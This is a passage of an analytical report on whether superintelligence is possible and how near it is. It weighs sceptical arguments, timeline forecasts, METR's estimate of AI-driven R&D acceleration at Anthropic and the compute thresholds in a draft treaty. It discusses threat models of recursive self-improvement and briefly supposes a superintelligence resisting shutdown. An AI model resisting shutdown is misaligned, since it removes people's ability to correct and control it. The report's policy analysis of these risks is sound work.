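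Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument rests on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The mean is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses. In the long run, almost everyone's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. A model's success on its training data guarantees later success only if the later data come from the same distribution, and human life keeps changing the distribution.

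This gamble is non-ergodic, but it can be described completely with two numbers and a coin. Landgrebe and Smith say that the simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument has to depend on features of those systems other than non-ergodicity. A method can also lose its guarantee of working and still work. People too learn from a past that differs from the future, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to situations for which it has had no preparation. Since they are materialists, their own account implies that at least one kind of physical system can do this.

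Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against two theoretical arguments for AGI. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't show that training will find the right network, and that they assume a fixed target function. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10^26 interacting particles in a brain. These are good answers to anyone who thinks that theory guarantees AGI, but they don't show that AGI requires such a simulation, since brains evolved without any model to work from.

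William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, made this objection to an earlier version of their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that human drivers don't predict traffic perfectly, and that a self-driving car could be good enough by having fewer serious accidents than they do. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith rule out "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open the unknown types. They had written that there are three types of logic a Turing machine can compute, and he names three more. He thinks they have shown only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. If so, their argument, like van Rooij's, applies to present methods and not to machines in general.

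Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Its auditors had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined had material flaws. But some flaws caused the tests to reject correct answers, which would make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that faulty tests are not evidence of impossibility.

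### Growth without an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that AI systems designing better AI systems would then quickly produce intelligence orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Chalmers had defended that idea with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, as in an example Chalmers considers, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began.

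Thorstad expects something closer to the second pattern, because good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across. Intelligence also grows more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that many readers will believe computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

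Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin by comparison. He observes that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

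Thorstad wins that exchange, but some of his own evidence doesn't point to slow growth. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because companies put far more labour and capital into them. If AI systems could do the research, companies could add researchers by copying software. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problems, so AI researchers would face it too. He is right, but that doesn't establish whether the difficulty or the workforce would grow faster.

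Thorstad writes that his reasons do not imply that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, only that its advocates need to give much stronger arguments. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 draft, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. ExpertFile's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024), a notice about the paper, omits this distinction and presents his target as the claim that "computer intelligence will surpass that of humans".

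Superintelligence does not require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he gives this as an example of growth too slow for the hypothesis he disputes. Legislators might still consider that fast. The threshold in the American bill is also far below a thousandfold advantage, and a machine that stopped improving at 21% above human level might already "exceed" human performance. If Thorstad is right, governments would have more time to watch and react, and he suggests that later generations, with more knowledge and money, might be better placed to act.

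### What failed verdicts prove

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the number of atoms split would double at every step. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

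Rutherford was right that the method of his day, firing particles such as protons at atoms, used far more energy than it released, because most of the particles missed. But he also rejected every other method, which was a mistake.

People remember this story because the expert was wrong. Few people tell the story of the French Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. It was right, decades before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. To measure how reliable verdicts of impossibility are, someone would have to count the correct ones too, and most of those left no record because nothing happened. Optimists about AI have also been wrong. I. J. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

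An expert's reasons are a better guide than anecdotes about other experts. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines of any design, and no engine has ever violated it. Landgrebe and Smith propose a comparably general barrier to AGI. But unlike perpetual motion, general intelligence already exists in nature, in eight billion people. This is evidence that AGI is possible, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence is, because nothing in nature outperforms us at every cognitive task.

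### How sure a critic has to be

Legislators could disregard what superintelligence might do only if they were nearly as certain that it is impossible as a patent examiner is about a perpetual-motion machine, and none of these arguments justifies that certainty. Someone who is 90% sure that Landgrebe and Smith are right must still allow up to one chance in ten that superintelligence is possible, and then has to ask how soon it might come, how much harm it might do and what would be lost by banning it. Chalmers says that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is reason to think hard about the form it would take. But it takes a stronger case to justify a law with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment than to justify thinking about the problem.

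Some critics who doubt that superintelligence is coming still want rules for AI. ITIF, for example, favours monitoring and audits. Thorstad thinks there is better evidence for problems with bias, transparency and labour-market distortions than for superhuman planners, and ExpertFile also lists misinformation, deepfakes and election interference among his concerns. He still considers "windfall clauses" important proposals, though less urgent if AI develops more slowly. These clauses would bind technology companies to redistribute profits above a certain level.

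## How far off is it, and how much can forecasts tell us?

Andrew Ng said in 2015 that there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, which was that nobody could do anything productive about it yet. His comparison combines two claims, that the danger is remote and that preparing early would be wasted effort.

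Stuart Russell answered him in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long it takes to prepare as well as on how far away the problem is. If astronomers spotted a large asteroid that would hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would advise waiting forty-nine years to start working on deflecting it. Russell also offered a different Mars comparison, saying that because companies already spend heavily on reaching human-level AI, the situation is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe there.

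Under Russell's rule, if superintelligence will arrive in 2050 and a country needs fifteen years to prepare, the country should start by 2035. But nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive the way astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit, so anyone who applies the rule has to rely on forecasts.

### Who expects what, and when

Some of the shortest published timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives new forecasts for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

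Three other groups collect many people's opinions. Metaculus, a website, combines volunteers' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at the leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

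Forecasts from AI companies include both company goals and personal estimates. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of scientific results in November.

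| Forecaster | Date | What would arrive | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | the same |
| Legg (Inc. Russia) | late 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | none stated |
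| OpenAI (The Indian Express) | November 2026 | AI that can advance research on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | a goal, not a forecast |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | AI that passes a long Turing test and assembles a model car, among other tests | median October 2032 | none |
| FRI panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | it arrives before 2100 |
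| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | median 2047 | science continues without major disruption |

Most rows concern AGI or automated research rather than AI that would greatly outperform everyone. But the American bill's first test has a lower threshold, requiring only that an AI exceed human performance in most domains. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, would meet that test, so its arrival date may matter more to a legislator than the date of a far more capable AI.

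The medians range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the questions differ. Metaculus's question requires a robot, and FRI's requires mastery of every desk job. FRI's median also assumes that there will be agreed AGI by 2100, though its panel gives a 20% chance that there won't be. Without that assumption, the median would fall some years after 2050. The two forecasts with the latest dates are also the oldest, and both groups answered before the events that led the other forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

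The AI Impacts survey gives reason to treat such forecasts with caution, because its results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. That 69-year difference is three times the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the FRI experts.

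### From researcher to superintelligence

Most forecasters don't give a separate date for superintelligence, because they think it depends mostly on what happens after AI can do AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects superintelligence to follow soon after that, since a company could have its AIs develop their own successors. In a model by Tom Davidson, one of those that Lifland and colleagues consult, superintelligence arrives in around a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. AI researchers as a group have been much less sure. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level.

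So the gap could be months or decades. Thorstad's arguments about bottlenecks and about ideas getting harder to find are reasons to expect a longer gap, and they would apply even if the first milestone arrived next year.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and favours slowing it down, is more cautious in his forecast than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a realistic possibility.

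### What the trends measure

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 80% of the time. This horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

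To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a growth rate and a target horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the target is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the four-hour horizon must grow 500-fold. That would take about nine doublings, or three years at the faster rate.

How long a horizon AI must reach is largely a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo was forecasting an Automated Coder, AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. He had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged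 by August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. METR has also run short of long tasks, and it warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, avoids the shortage by combining scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models that METR tested, a score five points higher went with an 80% horizon roughly twice as long. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel distrust single scales of this sort, and a different mix of benchmarks could give a different rate of progress.

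The most influential piece of evidence in the autumn of 2026 came from METR, which used a version of this index. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

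Anthropic's published figures were lower. It put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It gave a figure of 1.7 times in the card for the later Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher number because it included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for acceleration therefore depends a good deal on models that outsiders can't test.

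METR's estimate also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it covers models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can spend more on research in many other ways.

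Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but legislators still have to trust a conclusion whose basis they can't see.

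### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them.

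Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would not make overall progress twelve times as fast. Suppose half the time spent on a new model goes to work that AI speeds up by a factor of 12, and the other half, such as waiting for a long training run, is unchanged. The project would then take 54% of the original time, making it about 1.85 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate for the company.

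METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

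The AI Futures Project calls METR's findings the main reason for its new forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their various extrapolations give dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement among these dates provides less support than it seems to, because nearly all of the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic reported about itself, and errors in those would affect the forecasts together. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions.

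### Nine minutes at Google

Naam, a technologist and author, thinks that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at the work their own researchers give it. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from the Epoch index are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

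One explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes most messy tasks. Another is that METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

If AI improved at real work as quickly as it does on benchmarks, the thirty-threefold gap Naam found between the two would push the short forecasts back by less than two years. That is about five doublings, or twenty months at one every four months. But Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

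If that continues, the AI Futures Project's dates are badly wrong. But the figures cover a few months at OpenAI and a single period at Google, with nothing comparable from Anthropic. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the models, so if they give better models harder and vaguer tasks, the measured horizon can stay flat while the models improve. And AI that fails one long task in three can still save a lot of labour if someone can quickly identify the failures.

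### A proof nobody fully understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

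Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has passed every formal check so far. He published it as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a small, strict program can check each logical step. A day later, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within the week, and that mathematicians at Waterloo and MIT ran their own successful checks.

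International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, pointed out that no human fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided at the start of December whether to pay. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* records that by then nobody had documented a serious error, but nobody had completed a full independent human review either.

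Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky reasons that the methods should work for anything "you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making better AI.

The first half of that is plausible, and it also limits what the proof shows about other fields. A program can use Lean to check within hours whether an attempt has worked. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent check and rely on experiments that can't be hurried. This is how Claude can help settle a question that defeated mathematicians for 167 years while AI reliably completes only nine-minute tasks at Google. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and these sciences. A benchmark score is quick to check, but finding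 out whether an idea will still work in a much larger model may take months and a great deal of money. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on AI research being closer to mathematics than to biology, and METR's redacted evidence might have helped to show whether it is.

Later in November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. He thought upcoming models could automate AI research, and warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams also quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang runs a division called Superintelligence Labs, a name that Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) dismissed as marketing. He may know more about Meta's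 unreleased models than any outsider, but he published no evidence others could test, so his post adds little to the case for a short timeline.

### The sceptics

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, replied to Wang, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". Yann LeCun has argued since the early days of ChatGPT that making large language models bigger will not lead to AGI or superintelligence. He believes that a system needs to learn how the physical world works, and that text is a poor way to teach it. Semafor described his view as "more or less consensus" in January 2026.

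Even if LeCun is right that language models won't become superintelligent, he may be wrong about the date, because they could help researchers develop other systems sooner, including the kind he prefers. His argument supports a long timeline only if language models are also of little help to researchers, and METR's findings suggest otherwise.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, thinks these models are still unreliable on problems that differ from their training data. In September 2026 he denied that OpenAI's Astra was AGI. Few of the forecasters in the table would disagree, since they put AGI in the future. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away, because AI agents could not keep learning on the job and lacked other basic abilities. People often cite him as a sceptic, and by Silicon Valley's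 standards he was one. But his decade ends in 2035, which is earlier than the medians of the FRI panel and the AI Impacts survey.

### How well have forecasters done?

Early forecasts of AI were overconfident. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs', and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such forecasts deserved little trust, which is a reason to doubt any confident date, including a late one.

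Where recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by FRI, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that they had reached it. FRI said in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Even the AI Futures Project underestimated the pace. Three months before METR published, the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers.

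Forecasters were furthest off on the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier. The news also moved a betting market on P versus NP, another major open problem. Within a week, the price of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

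People repeat the forecasts that missed, such as Rutherford's "moonshine", and forget the ones that came true. Most of the recent underestimates also concern benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and progress has been quickest. They are good evidence that forecasters underrate that kind of progress, but weaker evidence about when AI will outperform people at everything else, where Naam's figures suggest that forecasters overestimate progress.

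The forecasts also change too much to base a statute on any single one. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2033 that July and 2035 by November. A year later he expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but before reading METR's findings he expected one in about 2030. Good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes, but if a forecaster's median has moved by years in both directions, the latest one isn't settled.

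### What "distant" can mean

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. The AI Impacts respondents' median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but they also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027. A person can consistently think that such AI is probably decades away and that it might arrive next year. A legislator who thinks the AI Futures Project has only a one in five chance of being right, and takes the middle of its range, must still allow a 10% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. How large a chance would justify a ban is a separate question.

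By Russell's rule, superintelligence is distant only if it is further away than the time needed to prepare for it. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and most of the Act's duties started later. An international agreement could well take longer. So superintelligence arriving in 2050 may count as distant, but 2035 is not clearly distant and 2027 certainly isn't.

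Neither side can choose among those dates with confidence on the current evidence. The case for superintelligence in 2027 rests heavily on one company's partly secret data, so campaigners can't present that date as an established fact. Nor can critics present superintelligence as a problem for another century, because even the FRI experts, the most cautious forecasters in the table, give an 80% chance that people will agree AGI exists before 2100. Critics can defensibly argue that nobody knows how far off superintelligence is, but that gives less reason to wait than if it were known to be far off.

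## Does waiting for evidence make control harder?

Lawmakers who wait will know more about AI, but they may find it harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this trade-off in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

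*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts one of Collingridge's own examples, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Later generations could see these problems, but by then they depended on cars.

Leaded petrol shows how slow late control can be. At its peak in the mid-1970s, it put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe, according to the European Environment Agency, and it took until 2012 for nearly every country to phase it out. Removing it did quickly reduce the lead in children's blood, but a lot of lead remains in soils and sediments.

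Evidence about the harm from lead also came late. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for the company that made the lead additive. Waiting for evidence helps only if somebody independent can collect and publish it. That is not assured with AI, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR found at the company.

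### Decisions that are cheap to get wrong

Collingridge thought that nobody could predict the effects of a new technology well enough, so people should expect mistakes and choose options that let them recover. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should ban technologies early.

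Genus and Stirling complain that many people who cite the dilemma neglect the rest of Collingridge's remedy. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they never depend on just one. He preferred technologies that perform tolerably even if the forecasts behind them are wrong, and those with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they abandon them. He wanted experts to face more criticism, since he found them too optimistic and too close to the organisations that commission their work. He distrusted large, inflexible projects, which he recognised by their long lead times, big units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

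He also described a "hedging circle". Electricity planners forecast high demand and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look right. His most general advice was to avoid any decision that people can't take in small steps.

Both sides of the argument about superintelligence can use this advice. If a superintelligence resisted being switched off, building one would be about the hardest decision to correct, whereas a parliament can repeal a ban. The industry also becomes harder to control over time, because companies that have paid for data centres and customers who have reorganised their work around AI will resist controls that would have affected them little a few years earlier.

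But a permanent ban is also a single large step, and laws become entrenched too. A new department acquires staff and a budget, firms that already hold approvals may welcome rules that keep out competitors, and researchers whose work becomes a crime move to other fields. It would also be hard to discover that a ban on superintelligence was mistaken, because nobody could build the system that would prove superintelligence safe. The Statement on Superintelligence does better by Collingridge's test than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, because it at least states conditions for ending the prohibition. But the scientific consensus it asks for would have to come from theory and from research on weaker systems.

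### The case against waiting

In November 2025 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit many existing models already exceed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

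One argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for a clear sign may get it from the model it wanted to prevent. This argument is strong if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, but weaker if warning signs appear in less capable models first. The hacking incidents that Sanders and Casar cite suggest that such warnings sometimes come, although in those cases they came after companies had built the models and put them to use.

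A trained model is also harder to govern than an untrained one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Running the finished model takes far fewer, and anyone who obtains the model file can copy it. If a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new models, and Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive. They see the same problem with a model that could do much of AI research by itself, because it might find more efficient methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

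AI chips are spreading. Scher and colleagues doubt that any state now runs a large secret AI facility, but they expect that some states may build one as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power. The researchers' plan depends on finding the chips that already exist. It would ban keeping more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

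These arguments don't all favour acting today. The one about trained models is a reason to act before a dangerous model exists. If that is fifty years away, a government could wait a long time and still act in time. Chips are spreading however distant superintelligence is, but those on sale now would be obsolete long before 2075. The main loss from a long delay would be the present arrangement, in which a few suppliers make nearly all of the chips and inspectors could trace where they go.

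### How quickly a compute limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, so any fixed limit on training compute weakens each year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 1.2 × 10^22 after four.

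If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log(100)/log(r) years to fall a hundredfold, from the draft's upper threshold to its lower one. That is 4.2 years at threefold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold. After that, a developer could use a run that nobody has to approve or monitor to reach an ability that once required a prohibited run.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. Both estimates predate the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic, so the rate may now be higher. A sixfold annual fall is therefore worth considering, although it lies just outside Ho's interval.

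| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Faster assumption | 6-fold | 2.6 |

The difference between the two thresholds matters a great deal to an inspector because the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, sixteen H100s, could practically reach only the lower one. At about half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, these chips together perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need two years for 10^24 operations, which few people would attempt, but only a week for 10^22.

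The compute needed may not fall this smoothly. Ho's team estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at once. But Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains come from techniques that help mainly at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, dangerous abilities would take longer to reach small clusters than the table implies.

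The calculation also assumes that research continues. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they want to do it here because research weakens the limit over time. Their arithmetic is therefore the strongest objection to laws that rely on a compute threshold alone. An ability that requires exactly 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill, would require only 10^24 after the same 4.2 years. A regulator could keep up by cutting the threshold threefold every year, but the rule would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think nobody should.

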